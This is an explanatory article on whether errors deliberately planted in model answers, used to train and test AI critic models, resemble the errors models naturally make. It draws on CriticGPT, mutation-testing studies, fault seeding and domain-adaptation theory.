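# Whether planted errors resemble the errors models naturally make

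## Critics, and why errors are planted in their training data

A critic is an AI model that reads a task and an answer to it, then points out flaws in the answer. The answer usually comes from another model and may be a program, a summary or a mathematical solution. To train or test a critic, researchers need answers with known flaws. They often make these by putting an error into an acceptable answer. This is called a planted error, or an inserted, injected or synthetic error. A natural error is one that a model or a person makes while trying to do the task correctly. Critics in use mostly face natural errors, so it matters whether the planted ones resemble them.

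Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, set the usual form of the critic's job, which is to read a question and an answer and write a critique in ordinary language. In one of their examples, the question asks for the setting of a story, the answer describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the answer should mention that the kingdom is in a video game. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, kept this form for computer code and had the critic attach each comment to a quoted piece of the answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the task was to open a file only if it lay inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also accept a path such as `/safedir_old/passwords`. CriticGPT,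 OpenAI's code critic, quoted the line and commented that a directory with a similar name would get through.

People who supervise AI want critics because much of that supervision depends on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only to the extent that raters notice mistakes. OpenAI reported that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and harder for raters to spot. The hope is that raters can confirm a bug a critic points out more easily than they could find it themselves. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, raters found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a critic's help.

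The other motive for building critics is the volume of code to review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic reviewer that by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. When McAleese and colleagues paid experienced contractors to review short programs, the median review took about fifty minutes. At that pace, 100,000 reviews would take about 83,000 hours.

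### One function, two bugs

HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks, includes one that asks for the distinct elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. This function does it:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return shared
```

An injector (the person, rule or model that plants an error) could change `intersection` to `union`. The function would then return every element in either list. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it would return [2, 3, 5, 8] instead of the correct [2, 3].

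*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports a different mistake that ChatGPT made on the same task. Its code sorted the list, but the last line amounted to `return list(set(shared))`, which turned the list back into a set, and a Python set does not keep its elements in order. The error doesn't show on easy inputs, because the standard Python interpreter happens to return whole numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order. The function passed HumanEval's own tests. Liu and colleagues exposed the error by passing [6, 8, 1] as both arguments, and the function returned [8, 1, 6].

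The code with the `union` bug handles that input correctly, because the union of two identical lists is also their intersection, but it fails HumanEval's simplest tests. A critic can find this planted bug just by comparing the code with the task, whereas finding ChatGPT's bug requires knowing a fact about sets and seeing that a needless last step undoes the step before it.

A single pair proves little, because someone who had seen ChatGPT's mistake could plant exactly that line, and a model could write `union` by accident. Determining whether planted errors resemble natural ones therefore requires comparing which errors appear in whole collections of each, and how often.

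The definition depends on what the author of the error was trying to do, which produces some odd cases. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent to add features to existing software and kept the results that broke a test. The researchers wanted bugs, but the agent was asked to write working code, so these count as natural errors.

### The reasons for planting

McAleese and colleagues list several problems with a seemingly simpler approach, in which a critic comments on ordinary model answers and people choose the best comments. Raters may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may overlook an important flaw that the critic also missed, and style influences their preferences. Many answers also contain no severe flaw, so the critic learns little from critiquing them.

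Planting helps with the rating problem because whoever plants an error knows where it is and can describe it. With that description, raters can check whether a critique catches this known error, called a reference bug, instead of relying only on a general impression of quality. McAleese and colleagues found that two raters agreed more often on whether a critique had caught the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Raters also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they were given a reference bug.

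Some injectors describe each error automatically. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models as code reviewers, used 13 rules to plant flaws such as missing null checks and hard-coded secrets in eight code templates, and each planted flaw came with an automatic record of the right answer. Somebody has to find natural errors before they can be described, and HumanEval's original tests missed many of them. When Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per task from about 10 to 764, models' measured success rates dropped by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts counted. They also found defects in 18 of the benchmark's reference solutions, or 11%.

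Another reason to plant errors is that suitable real ones can be scarce. Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, wanted pairs of faulty and repaired Java methods for crashes called runtime exceptions. Four established collections held 3,202 real bugs, of which 938 involved such crashes. Only 170 pairs had a repair that sat inside a single method and matched the crash, and 87 of those concerned one type of exception. Eslamloo and Roy used a language model to generate 4,275 validated pairs. Inserting errors by rule can be cheaper still. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, studied models that misquote or skip table entries, and inserted such errors by rule partly to avoid paying for a larger model to find and label real ones.

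Planted errors still need checking, because an edit may be harmless. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports a manual check of 65 planted edits that no test had caught. Of these, 9 had not changed the program's behaviour and 49 were serious bugs. Eslamloo and Roy ran 500 of their generated pairs and confirmed the intended bug and its repair in 84.2%, though some of the rest may also be valid.

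Errors are also planted because flawed answers can be scarce. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, wanted students in a first-year programming course to practise reviewing AI-written code, but the model kept getting the exercises right. Their system ran each program the model wrote against hidden tests. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the system asked the same model for five buggy variants and showed the student the first one that compiled and failed a test. When no variant qualified, the student got the correct program. Anyone who trains a critic on easy tasks faces the same shortage, and it grows as the models improve.

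McAleese and colleagues chose to plant bugs in ChatGPT's own answers, rather than use an existing collection of human bugs, because this keeps the material close to what a model writes. That is a fair argument about the code around the bug, but it doesn't show whether the model would have made that bug.

An injector, the source of a planted error, can be a person, a rule or a model. People edit an answer or write a bad one on purpose, as some of the summary writers in the study by Saunders and colleagues did. Rules make small mechanical changes, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and software testers call a program changed this way a mutant. Models plant errors when prompted. *Tricky²* (2026), for example, prompts GPT-5 to add exactly one bug from a fixed list of types and report its position.

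### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of real errors that a critic finds. Precision is the share of its comments that identify real errors, and the rest are false alarms. If a batch of programs contains 20 errors and a critic makes 30 comments, 15 of which each identify a different error, its recall is 75% (15 of 20) and its precision is 50% (15 of 30). The other 15 comments are false alarms.

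Neither number means much alone. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more. Mahmud (2026) notes in *RTLReviewBench*, a test of models that review hardware designs, that a reviewer that rejects most code will "catch" most bugs. The right balance depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall in the reviewer that programmers see, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They consider oversensitivity acceptable in the automatic checks used while training a code-writing model.

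Planted errors make a critic's recall easy to measure, but they help much less with measuring precision. If a comment matches the planted error, it counts as a hit. Any other comment may be false or may identify a natural error that was already in the answer, and a rater has to decide which without a reference. Measuring false alarms properly also requires answers known to be free of errors.

### Four questions in one

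Whether planted errors resemble natural ones is really four questions:

- Do planted errors fall into the same types as natural errors, in roughly the same proportions?
- Are they as subtle?
- Does a given reviewer find them as easily?
- Does skill that a critic learns on planted errors carry over to natural ones? This is called transfer.

Planted bugs can differ from developers' bugs in type but be about as difficult to fix. Sonwane and colleagues compared several collections of bugs, including SWE-smith, whose bugs come from rules and from models that rewrite parts of a program. Its bugs are more heavily skewed towards faulty logic and conditions than bugs recovered from developers' own code changes. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 repaired the two sets at nearly the same rate, 65.9% against 63.5%. These figures measure repair, which is a different task from critique.

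An error can be subtle and still easy to detect. Subtlety here means how rarely an error shows itself, which for code can be measured by the share of tests that expose the bug. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, the median share for model-planted bugs was roughly 10% to 30%. Ease of detection also depends on the reviewer. No test in HumanEval caught ChatGPT's sorting bug, but a programmer who remembers that sets have no order may spot it quickly. A planted error can also be easy to detect because the edit left a tampering artifact, such as a line in a slightly different style. A detector can learn to flag such artifacts without learning to recognize what is wrong with the code.

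Of the four, transfer is the hardest to predict from the others. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on planted errors failed to get models to correct themselves, even though the errors were modelled on mistakes the models tended to make. Yang and colleagues trained one small critic on natural table-reading errors and another on errors planted by rule, then tested both on natural errors. The critic trained on natural errors improved on the untrained model in every setting. The critic trained on planted errors improved when the test resembled its training material, but its performance declined on financial tables and on answers from a different kind of model. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the planted errors. In principle, a critic might instead learn from unrealistic bugs to compare code carefully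 with the task, which would help it with natural bugs too.

Planted errors need to be representative of natural ones when researchers use them to test a critic, but not necessarily when they use them to train one. If the errors in a test set are easier to catch than natural ones, the critic's recall will look too high, although the test may still rank several critics in the right order. In training, a critic can learn something useful from a lopsided mix of errors. Evidence that planted errors make a poor test therefore doesn't show that they make poor training data, or vice versa.

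Studies differ in whether they use planted errors for training, testing or both. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on critiques of ordinary model answers and tested it on deliberately misleading summaries, whereas McAleese and colleagues trained on planted bugs and tested on both planted and natural ones. When the same injector produces the training and test errors, a critic may score well partly because it has learned the patterns of that injector, so claims about transfer need a test on natural errors. Those tests are biased too. Trębacz and colleagues point out that their set of known issues contains only those that people had already identified, so a critic gets no credit for finding a bug that everyone else missed.

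## What a mismatch can do to a critic, in theory

A critic's recall on a collection of errors depends partly on what the collection contains. Suppose we sort the errors into types. Let $p_k$ be the share of planted errors that belong to type $k$, $q_k$ the share of natural errors that belong to it, and $r_k$ the critic's recall on that type. If the critic finds planted and natural errors of the same type equally often, then

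$$R_{\text{planted}} = \sum_k p_k r_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{natural}} = \sum_k q_k r_k .$$

Here is an invented example with three types of code error:

| Type of error | Critic's recall | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | 0.9 | 70% | 20% |
| Missed special case | 0.6 | 20% | 30% |
| Misread requirement | 0.2 | 10% | 50% |

Recall is 0.63 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.77 on the planted errors and 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.46 on the natural ones. The same critic scores better on the planted errors because most of them are of the type it finds most easily. An injector that favoured misread requirements would make the critic look worse than it is. If recall were equal on all three types, the shares wouldn't affect overall recall.

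Real lists of error types are longer. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares three published classifications of language models' errors, each with 8 to 20 named categories. With 17 types, a test set of 200 errors averages about 12 per type, too few to measure recall on each type well.

### When reweighting works

If only the shares differ, reweighting fixes the test. Each planted error gets weight $q_k/p_k$, which is about 0.29 for a wrong operator, 1.5 for a missed special case and 5 for a misread requirement. The weighted recall is then 0.46, which is the correct recall for natural errors. Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. In a test with 1,000 planted errors, the 100 misread requirements would carry half the total weight, and the result would be about as precise as one from 480 natural errors.

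Training can use the same weights to emphasize the neglected types, or the injector can plant errors in the natural proportions. Either way, someone has to collect and sort some natural errors to estimate those proportions. A modest sample may be enough. With 200 natural errors, the margin of error on a 50% share is about seven percentage points.

Reweighting can't help with a type of error that the injector never plants. If the planted errors included no misread requirements, the test wouldn't measure recall on half of the natural errors, so overall recall on natural errors could be anything from 0.36 to 0.86. A critic trained on the other two types might still learn to spot misread requirements, but no choice of weights would ensure it.

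It also fails if planted errors are easier to find than natural errors of the same type. The two bugs in the list function described earlier could both go under "misuse of sets", although one fails the simplest tests and the other passes the whole of HumanEval's test suite. If recall differs within types, the gap has two parts:

$$R_{\text{planted}} - R_{\text{natural}} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, r_k^{\text{planted}} + \sum_k q_k \left(r_k^{\text{planted}} - r_k^{\text{natural}}\right).$$

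Suppose recall on the three types of natural error is really 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Overall recall on natural errors is then 0.31, 46 percentage points below the planted figure. Reweighting removes the 31 points that come from the difference in shares, but not the 15 that come from the difference in difficulty. Splitting the types more finely, for instance by how many tests expose a bug, can help, but only if the injector plants some of the hard bugs.

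### The same error in a different place

A critic reads a whole answer, and whether `<=` is a mistake depends on the loop around it. So each kind of error must occur in the same contexts in the planted data as in natural data, and just as often overall.

Suppose an injector and a model make off-by-one errors equally often. The critic finds 90% of these errors in simple loops but only 30% in complicated index arithmetic. The injector puts 80% of its errors in simple loops, while the model makes only 20% of its errors there. The critic's recall is then 78% on the planted errors and 42% on the natural ones, even though the two sets would look identical if the errors were listed without the surrounding code.

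There are good reasons to expect such mismatches. Injectors usually start from acceptable answers, which are more common on tasks the model finds easy, whereas natural errors are more common on hard tasks. Injectors may also favour certain places in a program. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports tests of eight fuzzers, which look for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. The injected bugs lay disproportionately on the programs' main path, which skewed the results. When a model makes a mistake early in an answer, it writes the rest with that mistake in place, whereas editing a finished answer leaves later lines that fit the original. Matching the errors alone may therefore not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, the injector could reproduce nearly all of the model's own errors, but the training still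 failed.

### A bound on the damage

Domain adaptation is the study of how to train a classifier on one kind of data and use it on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on how badly this can go. They call the training data's domain the source, $S$, and the domain where the classifier has to work the target, $T$. Here the source is a set of programs with and without planted bugs, and the target is the programs that models ordinarily write. A classifier $h$ labels each program buggy or clean, and its error $\varepsilon(h)$ is the share of programs it labels wrongly. For every $h$ in a given class $H$ of classifiers,

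$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda .$$

In words, the error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus a penalty for the difference between the two kinds of data, plus the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both. The last term is $\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$. The difference between the two kinds of data, called the divergence, is

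$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left|\Pr_S[h \ne h'] - \Pr_T[h \ne h']\right| .$$

Any two classifiers from $H$ disagree on some fraction of source programs and some fraction of target programs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound. If a critic mislabels 5% of its training programs, half the divergence is 0.10, and $\lambda$ is 0.04, then the critic mislabels at most 19% of natural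 programs.

Measuring divergence doesn't require knowing which programs are buggy. For a closely related divergence, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source from target. If the classifier does no better than chance, the measured divergence is 0. If it separates them perfectly, the divergence is 2, the maximum, and the bound allows any error rate. Perfect separation could happen if the training programs all carried some mark that natural ones lack.

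Ben-David and colleagues also considered adding a few labelled examples from the target domain, here natural programs, to the training data. Suppose training gives weight $\alpha$ to the error on natural programs and $1-\alpha$ to the error on planted ones. This weighted error differs from the true error on natural programs by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda)$. In the example above, this bound is 14 percentage points with planted data alone and 7 with equal weights. But putting more weight on a small natural sample makes the result noisier, so the best $\alpha$ depends on how much data of each kind there is.

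The bound is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't mean that the critic will fail. A critic that ignores the telltale mark may do well on natural programs. A small divergence doesn't guarantee success either, because $\lambda$ could still be large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that measuring $\lambda$ usually takes some labelled target data. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that $\lambda$ is zero if the same true labelling rule holds in both domains and belongs to $H$. The rule is plausibly the same in both, since whether a program has a bug doesn't depend on who put it there, but it is much less plausible that $H$ contains a critic that applies the rule perfectly.

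The numbers are also hard to obtain. Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the bound, which grows with the VC dimension of $H$, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled programs from each domain, that term is about 0.68 at 95% confidence. With the same number of programs, it would be larger for large neural networks, which are far more flexible. For critics, the bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for calculating error rates.

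Finally, $\varepsilon_T$ counts missed bugs and false alarms together. If one program in 2,000 is buggy, a critic that never flags anything has an error of only 0.05% but a recall of zero.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Planted datasets often contain as many buggy programs as clean ones. In use, bugs may be much rarer, and this lowers precision even if every planted bug is perfectly realistic. Let $\pi$ be the share of programs with a bug, $r$ the critic's recall and $f$ its false alarm rate, the share of clean programs that it flags. Then

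$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Suppose a critic with a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.01 checks 20,000 programs. If half are buggy, it flags 9,000 buggy programs and 100 clean ones, so its precision is about 99%. If only 10 are buggy, or one in 2,000, it flags 9 buggy programs and about 200 clean ones, so its precision is about 4%. For at least half of its alarms to be right in the second case, it could flag no more than about one in 2,200 clean programs.

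*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites a bug rate of roughly one in 2,000 for real code. A critic has a much easier job when it reads a model's attempts at hard tasks. If one answer in five has an error, the same critic's precision is about 96%.

Some of this is a calibration problem. A critic trained on data that is half buggy will overestimate the chance of a bug where bugs are rarer. If its probabilities are reliable for the training mix, its developers can correct them for the actual rate. If that rate is one in 2,000, they divide the odds by 1,999, so "99% likely to be buggy" becomes about 5%. They can then set a stricter threshold for flagging bugs, which lowers recall somewhat.

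Critics vary widely in how often they raise false alarms. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of language models as checkers of financial statements, false alarm rates on clean statements ranged from 0 to 100% across 14 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 planted errors that were visible in the statements and raised no false alarms on 43 clean ones. But 43 statements are too few to establish a very low false alarm rate, since a checker with a rate of 6.7% would have a one-in-twenty chance of raising none. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean statements without a false alarm.

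### Fault seeding

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on 30 documents with five planted errors each. Any other finding counted as a false alarm, even if correct. By the 1970s, software testers were using such extra findings in a method called fault seeding. They planted known faults in a program, tested it, and used the results to estimate how many natural faults it had.

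If testers plant $S$ faults and find $K$ of them, along with $I$ natural faults, they can estimate the total number of natural faults as $E = IS/K$, assuming both kinds are equally easy to find. Suppose they find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 natural ones. They have found 75% of the planted faults, so if the 30 are also 75% of the natural faults, there were 40 and 10 remain. But if natural faults are half as likely to be found, the 30 are only 37.5% of them, so there were 80 and 50 remain. Estimating a critic's recall on natural errors from its recall on planted ones relies on the same assumption.

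The method is usually named after Harlan Mills of IBM. The US National Bureau of Standards's *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1981) credits the formula to his *On statistical validation of computer programs*, a 1972 report from IBM's Federal Systems Division. The earlier *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, traces the idea to an internal memorandum by Mills and credits M. Hyman with a variant called tagging, based on how biologists count animals by catching, marking and recatching them. In tagging, two people test the same program separately, and the faults the first tester finds are used in place of planted ones.

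According to the National Bureau of Standards, Mills assumed that planted and original faults had the same statistical properties and that neither the planting nor the testing was biased. In his formula, if testers find all $S$ planted faults and no more than $E$ natural ones, the confidence that the program has at most $E$ natural faults is $S/(S+E+1)$. Finding all 99 planted faults and no natural ones thus gives 99% confidence that the program has no natural faults. Finding all 9 planted faults and no more than 10 natural ones gives only 45% confidence that it has at most 10. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, later showed how to derive correct confidence limits. But such limits account only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

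Knight and Ammann (1985) tested the assumptions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, gives the results. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one planted error, from 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same job. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran, on average, before it failed. Both planted and natural errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, and the summary cites this as evidence that the two kinds are about equally difficult. The evidence is fairly weak, since two collections can both include very hard errors but differ in how many they include. Errors of the same type were not equally difficult, which is a problem for reweighting by type. A few planted errors corrected a natural one.

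Estimates can also be wrong when the natural faults themselves differ in difficulty. The Polytechnic Institute of New York report includes a made-up tagging example with 2,000 errors: 1,200 easy, 600 medium and 200 hard. One tester finds 500 and the other 580, with 170 in common, and the formula gives about 1,700. This estimate is too low because both testers tend to find the same easy errors. Separate estimates for the easy and medium errors are exactly right, but the hard errors can't be estimated because the second tester found none. If the testers somehow knew that 60% of all errors were easy, they could still work out the total from the easy ones alone.

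When *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* applied several such models to real data from software inspections, they also tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, reported the same tendency and proposed a correction based partly on past experience.

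False alarms push the estimate up instead. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that are never caught again and inflate the population estimate. In the example with 20 planted faults, if 6 of the 30 reported natural faults were false alarms, the estimate should have been 32, not 40.

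*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind fault seeding "troubling" but still prefers a prediction with known weaknesses to a guess. *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance* (1995) rejects the method for the final phase of testing. By then, the remaining faults are those that all the earlier tests missed, and it is very difficult to plant enough equivalent faults.

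## Comparing planted and natural errors by type, size and place

Researchers can measure how closely planted errors resemble natural ones in several ways. The simplest is to sort both collections into types and compare the shares. In the invented example from the previous section, wrong operators, missed special cases and misread requirements made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the planted errors, but 20%, 30% and 50% of the natural ones. The total variation distance adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the result:

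$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5 .$$

Half of the planted errors would have to change type for the shares to match. If a critic's recall depends only on the type of error, its recall on the two collections can't differ by more than this fraction times the gap between its recall on its best and worst types. Here the limit is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35, and the actual difference was 0.31.

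The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, $m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2$:

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k} .$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1, and in the example it is 0.22. It is more sensitive than the total variation to a type missing from one collection, which is useful because reweighting can't make up for a missing type. Suppose there are only two types. If one has a share of 50% in the first collection and 60% in the second, the total variation is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.007. If the shares are 0% and 10%, the total variation is still 0.1 but the divergence is 0.052.

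Both measures depend on the list of types. Merging two types never increases the distance between the collections, so a coarse list can hide a large difference. Small samples can exaggerate the difference. With ten equally common types and 100 errors in each collection, two samples from the same source would be about 0.17 apart in total variation, on average, by chance. The tool ERRANT assigns types to grammatical errors automatically, but people often have to assign them for errors in code.

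### Beyond types

Researchers can also compare errors by size and place. For code, a common measure of size is the number of changes needed to turn the correct program's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, into that of the faulty one. This is easy to measure for a planted error because the injector started from a correct program. For a natural error in model-written code, researchers have to find or write a nearby correct version, which may not exist if the model misunderstood the task. As for place, *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) suggests that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults.

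Coverage is the share of observed natural errors that an injector could reproduce. It doesn't measure how likely the injector is to reproduce them. An injector that made every possible one-word change would have perfect coverage of one-word errors, although most of its output might not resemble anything a programmer or model would write. *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) gives the example of a real Java bug in which a programmer wrote the variable `p1` instead of `p2`. An injector that swaps in a random variable from the same code can reproduce this bug, but even at the right spot it has less than a 15% chance of picking `p1`. The paper proposes using a language model to choose replacements that fit the context.

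A language model should give fairly high probability to errors it tends to make, so likelihood is one way to test whether a planted error resembles a natural one. But the result depends on how researchers combine the probabilities of the individual tokens (words or parts of words). *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) compared buggy and fixed versions of single Java statements using open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The lowest and highest token probabilities each consistently favored the fix. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the probabilities are distributed, favored the bug when the training data had contained only the buggy version. Yet when the models wrote the line themselves, they reproduced the bug far more often than the fix. A likelihood score is therefore a poor substitute for sampling the model and examining its mistakes.

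Researchers can also train a classifier to tell planted errors from natural ones, much as Ben-David and colleagues proposed for estimating divergence. If it does no better than chance, either the two sets are similar or the classifier is too weak to find the difference. If it does well, it may be detecting a difference unrelated to the errors. For example, the programs with planted errors might come from easier tasks. To check for this, researchers can train the same classifier on error-free programs from the two sources. If it separates those equally well, its success with the faulty programs is little evidence that the errors themselves differ.

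### The debate over mutants

Software testers have faced the same question about mutants. They use mutants to judge a set of tests, on the theory that a set that catches more mutants will also catch more real faults. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) names the two assumptions behind this. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs. The other, the coupling effect, is that tests good enough to catch simple faults will also catch complex ones. On this view, a mutant doesn't have to look like a real fault, as long as the same tests catch both.

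The early evidence was limited and contradictory. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reviews two studies of the same C program, which had 38 real faults. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants were a good substitute for real faults but that faults planted by hand were not. Namin and Kakarla repeated the work with a different tool and found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching the real faults.

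Just and colleagues then ran a much larger study. They searched the histories of five Java programs for bug fixes and narrowed 1,179 candidates to 357 faults they could reproduce and isolate. They generated 230,000 mutants from the fixed versions, changing only the classes (units of Java code) that the bug fix had touched. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If adding that test caught at least one more mutant, they counted the fault as coupled to mutants.

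By this standard, 262 of the 357 faults, or 73%, were coupled. For 32 of the other 95, stronger or additional mutation rules could have helped, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type. For the remaining 63, Just and colleagues saw no suitable rule. In 37 of these, the fix had been to change or rewrite the algorithm. In another, the code should have checked whether either of two numbers was zero, but it checked whether their product was zero. The computed product of two nonzero numbers can also be zero if the true result is too large or too small for the computer to represent.

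The 73% figure is generous, since catching a single extra mutant was enough to count. A test that runs new code will catch many mutants just by reaching them. Among the added tests that ran no new code, 40% caught no further mutants. The stronger evidence in favour of mutants comes from 35,141 automatically generated test sets. Sets that caught more mutants were more likely to catch the real fault, even after Just and colleagues accounted for how much code the tests ran.

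Stricter standards give lower figures. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) reports on 144 real faults and 32,002 mutants made with 31 rules. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few faults in algorithms or data structures. This is consistent with the 37 algorithm faults that Just and colleagues couldn't match.

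Language models can now write mutants too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared them with rule-made mutants on 851 real Java bugs. A bug counted as matched if the tests that expose it also caught at least one mutant. Wang and colleagues also scored how far the failing tests overlapped. If $F_m$ is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and $F_b$ the set that fail on the bug, the score is

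$$\frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m| \times |F_b|}} .$$

For example, if the bug makes four tests fail and the mutant makes nine fail, with three in common, the score is 3/6, or 50%. The table gives the results for two rule-based tools, PIT and Major, and two ways of prompting the model DeepSeek-V3. One is BugFarm, an existing method that first selects the lines to change. The other is a prompt by Wang and colleagues that includes six real bugs as examples.

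| Injector | Real bugs matched | Average overlap | Mutants that fail exactly the same tests as the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.0% | 10.1% |
| Major | 66.9% | 35.5% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with BugFarm | 58.9% | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the new prompt | 91.1% | 59.8% | 11.2% |

Using a model doesn't guarantee realism, since BugFarm uses one and did worse than Major on the first two measures. The new prompt did much better on both, but it was hardly more likely to produce a mutant that behaved exactly like the bug. It also produced about 60% more mutants than Major, which gave it more chances to match each bug.

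Memorization could explain some of the advantage, because most of the bugs were public long before the models were trained. Wang and colleagues therefore included 246 bugs from programming contests held between March and June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. With the new prompt, GPT-4o matched 85% of these, compared with 56% for Major. Its lead was at least as large as on the older bugs, so memorization is probably not the main reason for it.

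DeepSeek-V3's edits were still small. With the new prompt, 46% of its mutants differed from the original by a single change to the syntax tree, compared with about 69% of Major's, and 90% differed by no more than two changes. Few of them could be rewritten algorithms like those the rules could not handle in the earlier study.

Both studies also gave the injectors a large advantage by restricting them to code around the real bug. The results show whether an injector can make a similar error in the right place, not whether it would choose that place. A match between failing tests also matters less for a critic than for a tester. Two bugs may fail the same tests even though, for a critic that only reads the code, one is an obvious typo and the other takes several steps of reasoning to find.

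### The errors models make in code

The bugs in these comparisons were human ones. A critic of AI-written code needs to find a model's bugs, which may be different.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) is an early classification of the errors models make when writing code. It covers 333 faulty Python functions written for tasks from real open-source projects by three models that are now old (CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and OpenAI's Codex). Two reviewers labelled each function independently and agreed on 78% of them before discussing the rest. They identified ten patterns and could give a function more than one label. The most common were misinterpreting the task (21% of labels) and missing a special case (15%). Three patterns followed at just under 10% each: code that stopped before it was finished, calls to functions or objects that didn't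 exist, and "silly mistakes", such as an if-else statement with identical code in both branches.

Some patterns have no obvious counterpart among mutants. One task was to list a program's command-line flags, and Codex sorted them alphabetically although this wasn't requested, which made the answer wrong. Tambon and colleagues put unrequested additions like this in a separate category, which accounted for 12% of the labels for Codex's errors.

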